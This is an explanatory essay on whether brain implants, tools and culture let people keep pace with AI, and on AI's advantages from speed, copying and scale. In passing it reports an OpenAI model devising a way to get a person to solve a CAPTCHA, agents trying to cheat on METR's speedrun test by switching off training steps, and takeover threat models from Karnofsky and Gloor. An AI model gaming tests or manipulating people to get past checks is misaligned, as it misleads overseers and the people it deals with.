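Companies have good reason to keep adding electrodes even though thought is slow, because picking out a decision worth only a few bits can take a very detailed recording of the brain. *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, by Matt Angle of the implant maker Paradromics, compares this to reading a number plate with a speed camera. The plate holds only a few characters, but an eight-pixel camera could not read it.

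Jiang separates three meanings of "bandwidth": the number of signals a device can record or stimulate, the number of distinct brain states a computer can recognise in those signals, and the rate at which a person can form, confirm and express something she means. More electrodes increase the first and help with the second. They do much less for the third, because a word that becomes active in the brain may be only one of several the speaker is considering, and she still has to choose. Jiang thinks early gains can be large but later ones are increasingly hard to get.

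Brain implants can now be faster than some everyday ways of writing. The review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* gives the speeds of two systems that decode attempted speech. The other figures in the table below come from the same review, from Zheng and Meister, and from The New York Times.

| Way of producing words | Words per minute |
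|---|---|
| Implant decoding attempted handwriting (2021) | 18 |
| Typing on a phone | 36 |
| Typing on a keyboard, average | 51 |
| Implant decoding attempted speech, 125,000-word vocabulary (2023) | 62 |
| Implant decoding attempted speech, 1,024-word vocabulary (2023) | 78 |
| Typing on a keyboard, expert | 120 |
| Ordinary conversation | 160 |

The two speech systems got roughly 25% of words wrong. A 2024 system at the University of California, Davis, got about 3% wrong, at around half the speed.

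These devices record from the parts of the brain that control the mouth, face or hand. They pick up commands to the muscles, not thoughts that haven't yet been put into words. Healthy speakers already turn the same commands into speech, faster and with fewer mistakes than the devices do.

A faster connection would help a person with paralysis much more. If the analyst could write only five words a minute, typing would take her 200 minutes and the whole memo would take 355. A speech implant running at 62 words a minute would cut the total to about 171 minutes, less than half the time.

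Cursor control has come closest to matching healthy users. Neuralink reported in 2024 that its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, had reached 8 bits per second in a target-clicking game, and that its engineers scored about 10 with a mouse. Devices that stay outside the skull do far worse. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* found that people reached 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second with a mouse and 0.3 to 0.5 with Brainfingers, which needs no surgery. The two tests measure bits differently, so scores are comparable only within each test.

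Few people have these implants. About twenty had Neuralink's by early 2026, all in medical trials. In 2017, Musk forecast that healthy people could be getting implants within eight to ten years, or by 2027 at the latest. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don't Believe It* reported the forecast and said it would not happen. Merge Labs, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, also aims beyond medicine. It wants to connect with neurons through ultrasound and engineered molecules, without putting electrodes into brain tissue, but this approach is still at the research stage.

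Writing to the brain is much less advanced than reading from it. Jiang describes implants that give a person a sense of touch from a robotic arm, which helps her control it, and stimulators that respond to brain activity in epilepsy and Parkinson's disease. According to Zheng and Meister, all the patients who received early retinal implants remained legally blind, and the main companies went out of business, leaving the patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes.

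None of these devices can load a skill into the brain, and Jiang doubts that stimulation alone ever could. A pianist's ability depends on the size and strength of her hands, on what she hears and feels as she plays, and on years of correcting mistakes, so her brain activity would not fit another person's hands. An implant might speed up practice by giving better feedback, but the learner would still have to practise. Plain facts would not need the same fit with the body, and Jiang leaves open whether a device could write them into the brain.

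### Adding tissue as well as wires

If the brain's own capacity is the limit, one response is to add brain tissue. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) compares linking the brain to external computers, adding a brain organoid (brain tissue grown from stem cells), and combining the two.

The argument against relying on the link alone concerns consent. Kitamura assumes that a decision is a person's own only if her brain does the processing that settles it. External computers can grow without limit, but the information she exchanges with them, *I*, cannot exceed what her brain can handle, Φ. Her capacity to consent is then

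$$g(\Phi,I)\le g(\Phi,\Phi)$$

where *g* rises with both quantities. The right-hand side is fixed for a given brain, so better computers cannot raise it. Kitamura also assumes that AI's ability grows exponentially, and so it eventually passes anything a person with only a link can meaningfully approve. An organoid raises Φ itself, but at the risk of changing who the person is, and that risk grows with the size of the tissue. The hybrid needs less added tissue for the same total capacity, so Kitamura prefers it.

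The model contains no data, and its conclusions follow almost directly from its assumptions. It assumes that organoids can grow without limit if the engineering is good enough, although nobody yet knows how to integrate such a hybrid with a human brain. The hybrid's capacity for consent depends on its living tissue, so the tissue would have to keep growing to keep up with exponentially improving AI. That growth would increase the risk to identity, a problem the comparison hides. The consent argument is still useful because it applies to any system in which a machine does most of the thinking and a person approves the result.

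### Screens and cyborg horses

Someone who rejected the 10-bit estimate could still doubt that implants would let people keep up with AI. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "No" to its title question.

On input, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that screens already move information from the internet into the brain, and that the visual system is very good at absorbing words. To beat reading, an implant would have to connect new knowledge in the right way to what a person already believes and can do, not just deliver it. Scientists are far from understanding the format in which brains store such things. Yudkowsky and Soares add that if scientists began to work it out, the partial results might help AI researchers before they helped anyone with an implant.

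For output, they say keyboards, mice, joysticks and steering wheels are hard to beat. The mouse scores support this for healthy people.

The two authors' main argument is about timing. A cyborg horse that keeps up with a racing car is possible in principle, but nobody could have built one with the technology of 1908, when the Model T appeared, even with a twenty-year head start. The car was a much easier way to go fast because its designers did not have to work around a horse. Similarly, improving a machine is easier than improving a living brain. And if a person with an implant could one day control ten computers at once, an AI could control a million, ten thousand times faster.

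The analogy works well against the hope of matching AI at the same tasks, but less well against Pugnet, who wants people to keep directing AI, since a rider can steer a horse that runs much faster than she does. Steering may not need much bandwidth, however. Jiang notes that a few words can convey a great deal when speaker and listener share a background, and a short instruction to an AI agent can now set off days of work. Understanding what the agent has done is harder for the person. A 10,000-word report takes 42 minutes to read at a typical speed of 238 words a minute, and an implant would not save much of that time if the reader needs it to understand the report.

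### What a faster link could still be good for

The best reply from the interface side comes from Angle, who grants that people make decisions at no more than about 50 bits per second but argues that life consists of more than decisions. He imagines a fairground game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and into the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each picture calls for a one-bit decision. A paralysed player could win by telling a robot "left" or "right", but she would not get to throw or feel the ball, and she would miss all the fun.

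Angle uses the example to answer Zheng and Meister's suggestion that a computer could describe the scene to a blind person in words, or that a paralysed person could control a robotic suit with a few spoken commands. He agrees that such tools are useful now. But sighted people would not swap their eyes for a narrator, and he sees no reason to expect disabled people to settle for one. He also suggests that implants might one day produce rich experiences from fairly little data, by reaching parts of the brain where much of the compression has already happened. Angle has a commercial interest in this, but his point about experience holds regardless. It justifies high-bandwidth implants as medicine, and perhaps as entertainment, but gives little reason to expect that they would help healthy people think or work much faster.

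Licklider's diary supports the case for faster work better than the memo example, which holds the job fixed. He found that what he chose to attempt depended to an embarrassing extent on how much clerical work it involved. Removing a small delay can therefore change what a person tries. An analyst who could test an idea the moment it occurred to her might test fifty in an afternoon instead of five, and write a different memo. Even if that effect is real, it might not require an implant, since better software and faster AI shorten the same delays.

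A direct test would be whether a healthy person with an implant can compose original text much faster than she can dictate it. If she could, speech would have been limiting how fast she expressed her thoughts. The 2023 speech implants ran at less than half the speed of conversation.

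## Does capability come from tools and accumulated knowledge?

The analyst in the memo example can read, build a spreadsheet and lay out an argument, all of which other people invented long before she was born. In the tool-based model, inventions like these explain most of what she can do.

Engelbart gave an early and unusually exact version of the model in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He argued that a capability belongs to a system made up of a person and four "augmentation means". These are artifacts (physical objects, from pencils to computers), language (the concepts a person thinks with as well as the words for them), methodology (the procedures she uses to organise her work) and training (the practice she needs to use the other three well). Engelbart abbreviated the whole system to H-LAM/T, for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained.

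Engelbart thought people solve all complex problems in small steps, because a mind can't take large ones. Tools, words and methods break a large problem into steps of that size. Someone who grew up without cars or libraries has the same senses, muscles and basic mental abilities as a city dweller. He can't drive through traffic or request a book, but he could learn to do both one small step at a time. A person can plan and compose a short memo in her head, but she may need paper at every stage of a long one.

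As Licklider's diary suggested, a new tool can be worth much more than the time it saves. Engelbart imagined a typewriter with a pen-like reader attached. When the writer swept the reader over a line of an old draft, the machine would type the line again, much as copy and paste does now. Although copying is a minor part of writing, a writer who could rearrange text easily might write down her ideas in any order and sort them afterwards, or keep files that used to be too much trouble to maintain. Engelbart had no measurements of such effects. He admitted that no existing theory could evaluate the system as a whole, so anyone who wanted to improve it would have to experiment.

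Engelbart also doubted that intelligence sits in any one part of a system. Someone looking for the source of a computer's clever behaviour could search from the program down through the machine's basic commands to its circuits and transistors without finding it at any level. He concluded that intelligence depends on organisation, if it depends on any one thing.

Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, applies similar reasoning to companies. He quotes the technologist Ramez Naam, who in 2010 described the chip maker Intel as a superhuman intelligence that improved itself. Teams of people and computers designed each generation of chips, and the faster chips made the computers better at designing the next. Yet Intel's growth slowed as the company got bigger. Vinding takes this as a reason to doubt that AI designing AI would set off an intelligence explosion, since even a million times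 as many software engineers would soon run short of hardware and energy. The comparison is imperfect, because Intel's human designers did much of the work and did not get faster with each generation of chips.

### Cumulative culture

*The Augmentation System Framework* (1988) quotes Engelbart's later view that augmentation systems have always existed, and that people often developed them unconsciously through social and cultural evolution.

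Joseph Henrich, a biological anthropologist at Harvard, argues that human brilliance comes from sharing information within communities and across generations. Each person can then draw on a shared "cultural brain", as Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) describes it. This process is usually called cumulative culture, because each generation adds to the skills it inherits. Henrich likes to use cooking as an example. People have short colons and much smaller stomachs than he would expect in a primate of their size, because cooking does part of the work of digestion. Culture has changed the human body, which now relies on a skill people have to learn.

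Culture also needs brains that can hold it. Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique* describes a study that attributes human intelligence to an ability to handle much more information than other animals can in many areas at once, from language to social situations, rather than to any single feature such as tool use or social reasoning. If that is right, culture is partly a product of greater brainpower, which lends some support to the intelligence-based model.

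### People and lions

Baumann and Gloor's conversation, which uses the example of a lion eating Einstein, is largely about how much of human capability to credit to tools and accumulated knowledge. Baumann said that people beat lions with weapons, which took thousands of years of cultural evolution to develop. Without technology, he said, a person and a lion "rule the Earth equally little". Gloor replied that early humans wiped out large animals on several continents. Baumann objected that a species isn't an agent that accomplishes things. In his view, people had moved into a new way of life, and some animals were not adapted to the result. The extinctions don't settle much either way, since the hunters already had spears and fire.

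Gloor's better argument is that a lion could not use a weapon even if it had one. He thinks species above a certain threshold of intelligence can get all the benefits of culture, and that people are above it while lions and chimpanzees are below. Even a society that did everything it could to educate chimpanzees would not teach them very much.

Baumann suspected that the threshold exists only because people made all the tools for people. Gloor asked whether lions could then make people miserable in a world full of tools tailored to lions. Baumann said yes, or at least that chimpanzees or elephants could. Nobody would build such tools, but they are physically possible. Gloor then asked what it would mean to tailor a tool to a less intelligent user, since the point of intelligence is to make the most of tools. Baumann partly conceded this, but added that elephants have bigger brains than people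 and mostly use branches to scratch themselves, so big brains must be good for other things too. His idea of tools for less able users looks less strange now that people who can't program can ask an AI to write programs for them.

Gloor also listed the features of an environment that make intelligence useful. It should follow regular laws and be complex but predictable. It should have many aspects to explore, plenty of data, and a lot left to discover. Insights should carry over from one part of it to another, as when the same programming language works on computers everywhere. Earlier efforts should have left behind things that newcomers can use for their own ends. A modern city has far more of these features than a savanna.

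Gloor thinks the best poker player today probably has a smaller edge over the average player than the best player had five years earlier, because teaching sites and solver software have brought the game closer to being solved. Better tools have made talent matter less in poker, but he regards it as an exception and expects tools to magnify small differences in intelligence in the world at large. He concludes that a quick takeover by AI becomes more likely as technology advances. Vinding gives reasons to expect the opposite: in a more technologically advanced society, everyone else would be more capable too, an AI would have more technology to master, and people would know more about the risks.

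Vinding credits tools even more than Baumann does. He says that it is "tools all the way down", and counts hands, vocal cords, upright walking and the brain itself as tools. A clever head with no arms or legs could do nothing about an approaching lion. He doesn't deny that IQ matters, and compares it to GDP, a single number that predicts a lot while summing up countless separate things. But if the brain counts as a tool, capability comes from tools by definition, and his position no longer helps anyone decide whether to improve the brain or the laptop.

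Baumann and Gloor disagree less than they seem to. If intelligence and tools multiply each other, we can't say how much of our capability comes from each, just as we can't say how much of a field's area comes from its length. But either can explain a difference in capability, depending on which one varies. A chimpanzee and a child raised in the same house by the same teachers differ mostly because of their brains, while a child born today and one born 20,000 years ago differ mostly in the tools and knowledge other people can give them.

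### What the chimpanzee comparison leaves out

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) uses the second of these comparisons to argue against the chimpanzee analogy, the evidence that supporters of the intelligence-based model favour. He grants that people are better at a wide range of mental tasks, though chimpanzees have better working memory and can beat people at some video games. But he says the differences that mattered most between an individual human and an individual chimpanzee were that humans can learn language, are strongly inclined to learn from each other, and cooperate well within their groups.

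Most of the gap in power between chimpanzees and modern humans opened long after early humans appeared. Early humans had brains similar to ours and presumably about the same potential to learn mathematics and science, but there was no one to teach them.

Vinding adds that this growth was a "zero-to-one" change, which can happen only once. People went from no physics to predicting the movements of the planets very accurately, and an AI could improve those predictions only slightly. People also went from using only the energy they digested to using hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. An AI might use more, but he calls that a merely quantitative difference.

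His point about early humans is strong, but the claim that nothing similar can happen again is weaker. Before language existed, no one could have named it as the missing step, so our inability to name the next step is weak evidence that there isn't one. Quantitative differences can also be decisive. An army with machine guns would defeat an army with spears, even though both have language and cumulative technology.

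Vinding's chess example has the same problem. He puts an early beginner at about 300 Elo points and the best possible machine at around 3600, only about 700 above the best human. Most of the scale therefore lies within the human range. But a player rated 700 points below an opponent has an expected score of less than 2%, so even that small part of the scale is enough to make the weaker player lose almost every game.

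### People with AI as the standard

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor turned the tool-based model into a general argument about AI. They argue for measuring power instead of intelligence, which no one can define well enough to rank different species. People's power has grown enormously through knowledge and technology, while their biology has hardly changed. In their view, modern people are already "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology.

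AI is another technology of this kind, so Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with people who use it. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than "people acting with the help of AI". They make an exception for tasks that depend on very fast calculation, such as chess, where a person can rarely improve on the machine's move. In the few real-world tasks that need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic systems for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole system.

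In his slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan explains why he expects such exceptions to be rare. In *AI as Normal Technology*, he separates three limits on human ability: computation, which limits people at chess; intrinsic limits, as in writing; and missing knowledge, as in medical research. Faster computation directly removes only the first limit, and he thinks most tasks aren't like chess. He and Kapoor make the same prediction about persuasion as about forecasting.

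The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid progress, found the objection to "intelligence" unhelpful. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* borrows a joke from a 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses similar reasoning to "prove" that no machine can be larger than a person. Size has several dimensions, a long thin snake is hard to rank, and a person standing on a train is in some sense larger than the train. But a jumbo jet is still larger than a person.

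The AI Futures Project also makes the familiar argument that evolution on the savanna had no reason to perfect human abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that this misreads them, because they don't think human ability is fixed by biology. They never meant that a savanna-dweller brought to the present could predict elections. Better AI raises what people can do, so both sides of their comparison improve.

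This is a fair standard for judging what a society can do, but a poor test of whether people still contribute anything. A person with an AI can always copy its answer, so as long as she knows when to do so, she can't do worse than the AI alone. The pair would therefore pass the test even if she contributed nothing.

### AI uses tools too

The main reply to the tool-based model's optimism is that AI agents will usually be able to use new tools too, unless someone deliberately reserves them for people. Companies have good commercial reasons to make software for AI, whereas nobody had a reason to make armour for lions. Agents can also use software without a screen, sending commands and receiving results as text, which avoids the clicking and reading that slow people down.

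The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues against the hope that AI could remain an adviser. A "tool AI", such as a route planner, calculates the options and leaves a person to decide and act, while an agent acts on its own. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, then by Amdahl's law speeding up the rest can at most double the system's speed, and a rival firm that removes the person will win.

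Gwern expects agents to be more intelligent than tool AIs as well as faster. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a question, and when to consult a database, another program or its own long-term memory. It can also do whatever a tool AI does by answering and taking no other action, so once it has learned when acting doesn't help, it should do at least as well as a tool AI working alone. Whether it beats a tool AI and a person together depends on what the person adds.

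Testing the same model with and without tools shows how much the tools help. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, describes Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. The scores below for Claude Mythos Preview come from the reference page *Humanity's Last Exam*, those for DeepSeek-V4-Pro from LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, and those for the other four models from Wizwand's *Reasoning & General on HLE*.

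| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42.7 | 60.0 | 17.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.5 | 51.8 | 20.3 |
| GLM-5 | 30.5 | 50.4 | 19.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.1 | 40.8 | 15.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 24.8 | 42.8 | 18.0 |

Mythos Preview led DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 14 points when neither had tools and by 5 when both did, so tools closed about two thirds of the gap. DeepSeek-V4-Pro with tools also beat Mythos Preview without them. Mythos Preview had less room to improve, which explains part of the change, but tools also eliminated a smaller share of its errors, about 18% compared with 30% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. On this exam, tools made the difference between the two models matter less, as they did between poker players. Gloor would expect tools to magnify the difference in a richer environment. The other four models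 show no clear pattern.

Some of Mythos Preview's gain may come from thinking for longer rather than from its tools. It could search the web, open pages and run code, but it could also work through up to three million tokens (words or pieces of words) per question. A model with web access might also find the answers online. For Mythos Preview, the testers blocked sites known to discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if they confirmed that the model had found it on such a site. DeepSeek did not say which tools its model had.

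### Tools that are hard for AI to use

Much of what people use is harder for an AI to access through a text interface than an exam question is. Baumann thought an AI could readily acquire the knowledge on Wikipedia, but he was less sure about unwritten knowledge and tools that need a body.

Self-driving cars show how slowly a machine can learn to use a physical tool. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a chess program can learn by playing itself for a few hours, but driving took over two decades because safety limited how quickly developers could collect experience on real roads. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours. On this view, driving took so long because AI needs too much data, and that may change. The reply is persuasive about how quickly AI could learn to drive, but an AI that learned as fast as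 a teenager would still need a car to use that skill.

Unwritten knowledge includes how a particular laboratory gets an unreliable machine to work, or which colleague actually makes the decisions. Narayanan says that learning from the internet is over and that AI now has to learn by doing. The need for unwritten knowledge may be one reason OpenAI's agents do worse on its researchers' real tasks than METR's tests would suggest. But AI can now collect some of this knowledge from its conversations with users. The AI Futures Project notes that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and asks how efficiently it would have to learn to get something useful from them.

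Trust is harder to measure, and the two sides cite very different figures for doctors. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up one percentage point from 2023. Both figures are old. Even in the higher figure, the doctors consult an AI and then make the decision themselves, under their own licences and at the risk of a malpractice suit.

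An AI has no medical licence and can't own a company or sign a contract in its own name, but it can rely on someone who can. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a forum post, describes an interview in which Narayanan imagined that chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI systems, and questions whether "normal" is the right word for that. The executive would still sign for the company, but the AI would supply most of the judgement. An AI without a body can also get a person to act for it. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just tools?* describes an OpenAI model that thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles that websites use to keep machines out.

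The tool-based model therefore favours different investments in human augmentation from the other two models. Better software helps a person, but AI agents will soon have the same software. Hands-on experience, local knowledge and other people's trust are harder for an agent to acquire, so they should keep their value for longer. Better robots and more practice could reduce that advantage. But an AI can't obtain legal standing by becoming more capable, because people would have to change the law.

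## What do speed, copying and scale add?

An AI that thought no better than the analyst in the memo example, and used the same software, would still have advantages over her because it runs on a computer. Its owner could run it faster or start a million copies of it. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) sorts such advantages into four categories. Its term "digital minds" covers AI and people who have moved into a computer by whole brain emulation.

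Hardware advantages come from faster or larger computers. A mind that runs just 10% faster gains more than an extra month every year. Self-improvement advantages come from the ability to change one's own workings. A digital mind could replace a slow algorithm with a better one, which can matter more than new hardware. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became about 43 million times faster at solving a standard production-planning problem. Better algorithms contributed a factor of roughly 43,000, compared with 1,000 from better machines.

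Co-operative advantages include copying, sharing skills and working without conflicts of interest. Members of a large human group are tempted to let others do the work, because one person's effort makes little difference. Copies that cared only about a shared goal would not have this problem. The last category, human handicaps, covers the biases and convenient beliefs that distort people's reasoning. Sotala thought an AI might never have them, but language models can pick up human errors from the writing they are trained on.

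One objection is that companies and governments already have many of these advantages. Sotala cites an argument that such organisations are intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, and that AI would only make them stronger. He replies that an organisation can do more things at once by hiring people, but can't make any of them think faster. Organisations also get less efficient as they grow, and internal interest groups can pull them away from their original goals.

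### Firms made of copies

In his 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company without those weaknesses, in which every worker and manager is an AI that can do basically anything a person can. He says he is only 25% sure that this picture is roughly right.

Companies now spend years finding and training good people. Patel asks what Google could do with a million copies of Jeff Dean, one of its best-known engineers. It could also copy whole teams that work well together, or its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Pichai has about 200,000 employees and learns what they are doing mainly from filtered reports. If each of them sent him 500 words a week, reading one week's reports would take him about 7,000 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. Copies of an "AI Sundar" could read everything, review every change to Google's software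 and answer every customer.

But if a thousand copies each read a thousandth of the reports, each copy would know no more than a middle manager does. Patel proposes merging what they learn into a central AI through written summaries, the copies' internal representations, or direct changes to the central AI's weights (the numbers in which a neural network stores what it has learned).

The firm could also spend more on the roles that matter most. Patel thinks it might be sensible to spend $100 billion a year running the central AI, because one good strategic decision could be worth billions. For routine jobs, the firm would use smaller, cheaper models trained to imitate larger ones, a technique called distillation. A firm that worked well could also copy itself exactly. Patel takes this idea from Gwern, who argues that companies can't do this now because they are made of people.

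Copying is the least speculative of these advantages, since AI companies already run many instances of each model. Merging copies is much less certain, because it would have to preserve what each copy learned without damaging what the others knew. Patel suggests in a footnote that copies might do better to keep communicating in something like words, because having to compress an idea can turn it into an insight. Musk, by contrast, complained about having to compress ideas into speech. Patel also thinks that a very large firm could lose touch with what customers want, and that its shareholders would know almost nothing compared with the AI running it.

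### How fast does a model think?

AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* gives the figures behind Bostrom's ten-million-fold ratio between processor and neuron speeds. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor goes through about two billion cycles a second. Signals travel along nerve fibres at up to 120 metres a second, but light can carry them between processors at 300 million metres a second. If any two parts had to be able to exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds, a brain could be at most 60 centimetres across, while a computer could be about 1,500 kilometres across.

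This doesn't mean that a computer thinks ten million times faster than a person, because producing even one word takes an enormous number of processor cycles. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion arithmetic operations per token. A processor that did one operation per cycle, at two billion cycles a second, would take between 50 seconds and five minutes to produce each token. Models can hold a conversation only because AI chips do a vast number of operations at the same time. The brain also works in parallel, using nearly 100 billion slow neurons.

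Output speed is a better measure. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support* (2026) assumes that one AI worker produces about 57.6 million tokens in a 160-hour month, or 100 tokens a second. Denain and his co-authors put human thinking at about 380 words a minute, or roughly eight tokens a second. The model would then produce tokens about 12 times as fast as a person thinks and nearly 30 times as fast as a person talks. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, expects somewhat more from future AI, describing in *The Adolescence of Technology* systems that take in information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed.

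Counting tokens overstates how fast models work, because they often need many more tokens than a person would for the same job. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and a million tokens. At 100 tokens a second, that takes between 17 minutes and almost three hours. METR found that when agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people, which fits the faster end of that range.

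A company can't make one instance a thousand times faster just by giving it a thousand times as many chips. A model normally generates tokens one at a time, so part of the work has to happen in sequence. It is much easier to use the extra chips to run more instances.

### How many copies could run?

The number of instances a company can run at once, *N*, is

$$N=\frac{C}{c}$$

where *C* is the computing power it has available and *c* is the computing power one instance uses, both in operations per second.

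Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia. In 2025 about half of OpenAI's computing went to running models for users, which suggests about 870,000 chips for that purpose. Each can do at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, but Denain and his co-authors assume that chips running models reach only 5% to 30% of their maximum. At 10%, *C* is about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations a second.

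To estimate *c*, suppose each instance produces 100 tokens a second and each token takes 250 billion operations, a figure within the range for GPT-5. Each instance then uses *c* = 2.5 × 10¹³ operations a second, and *N* is about 7 million.

That number is very rough. It ranges from 1.4 million instances under the least favourable assumptions about chip use and operations per token to about 50 million under the most favourable. Newer models may need more computing power than GPT-5, and these chips are already busy serving OpenAI's roughly one billion users.

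In a piece published by Epoch AI, Denain and colleagues estimated how many workers, rather than instances, OpenAI's output equals by comparing the tokens it produces with the tokens a person would need. If a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought, OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day do the work of 80 million people. If the number of tokens GPT-5 uses on real software tasks is a better guide, they do the work of 2.4 to 24 million. The combined estimate is 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. This estimate matches the number of instances above only by coincidence, since it measures something else and assumes roughly half as many chips. It also applies only to tasks that the AI can do.

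The best-known estimate of this kind is much higher. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, imagined a company that had just trained the first AI able to do any job a person could do remotely. His Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky used the number to argue that AI could overpower humanity without being cleverer than people.

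He was describing a company in about 2036. Even at their theoretical maximum, all of OpenAI's chips in late 2025 would have needed about nine years to do 10³⁰ operations. But his figure is not absurd for the world as a whole. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Google has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total. That puts the world total at about 20 million, which could run about 160 million instances if used as in the calculation above.

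The answer depends heavily on *c*, the number of operations per second each instance needs. Sotala used 10¹³ in his estimate, a tenth of Karnofsky's figure. A common estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁵, and if each instance needed that much, OpenAI's 870,000 chips could run only about 170,000 instances.

### People and agents on the same budget

The value of these advantages is easiest to judge when people and AI get the same time or money. In RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that METR published in 2024, the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. The experts narrowly led at eight hours and scored twice as high as the agents at 32 hours. Like o1 on *PaperBench*, the agents made fast progress and then got stuck.

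*ResearchGym* (2026) tested a later generation of agents on five research tasks. The agents stopped improving after about nine hours. One run beat the human reference solution on a task from a prominent 2025 conference paper, but the agents could not do this reliably.

Comparing people and AI agents by time is awkward when an agent can run as a thousand copies, so METR (2026) proposed comparing them by cost. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which it and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. Two of the most active volunteers told METR how long their work took, which suggested that each further 1%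 reduction cost about $2,500 of labour.

METR then ran agents on the problem, with budgets of around $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains that held up when checked again. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, which people could have achieved for roughly $2,500 and $3,750. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, while people had put about $250,000 worth of effort into the contest in total. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' changes were usable, but that most were minor. The agents also tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

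Newer models have done far better at a related contest. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs in which agents worked alone to improve the optimiser, the part of training that adjusts a model's weights. The starting score was 3,290 and the human record was 2,600 (lower is better). GPT-5.5 closed 8% of the gap, Claude Opus 5 closed 54% and Claude Fable 5 closed 82%. Fable 5 had closed only about 41% after 24 hours. It doubled that over a run of more than eight days, while the agents of 2024 got stuck earlier.

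The contest is an imperfect test of independent research. METR warns that an agent looks better than it is if it has already seen people's later solutions, in training or online, and any public contest carries that risk. But the record is also hard for a single run to match, because it is the best result of a whole community.

### What extra copies can't speed up

If one agent makes good progress for $1,000, a second copy often won't add as much again. METR explains this with what it calls an apple-picking model. An agent finds the kinds of improvement within its reach, much as a picker takes the apples from the lower branches. A second copy has the same reach, so it finds little left. People fall behind the agent at first but can keep going, because they can find kinds of improvement that the agent can't.

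Copies have a similar problem when they check each other's work. A crowd's median usually beats most of its members only because people make different mistakes. Suppose *n* copies each estimate some quantity, each with an error of variance σ² and no overall tendency to guess too high or too low. If ρ is the correlation between any two copies' errors, the variance of the error in their average is

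$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and a thousand copies reduce the variance a thousandfold. If ρ is 0.5, a thousand copies do no better than two independent estimators, and if ρ is 1, they do no better than one. A company can lower ρ by giving the copies different information and instructions, or by mixing models from different makers, but it then loses some of the easy co-operation between identical copies.

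Some work also can't be divided. If each step of an argument depends on the one before, extra copies help little, because the steps that must be done in order limit the total speedup (Amdahl's law). But people with more processors take on bigger jobs. The computer scientist John Gustafson, whom Sotala cites, noticed that the part that can be split then grows while the rest stays about the same size. A firm with a million AI engineers might not write one program much faster than a firm with a thousand, but it could write many more programs.

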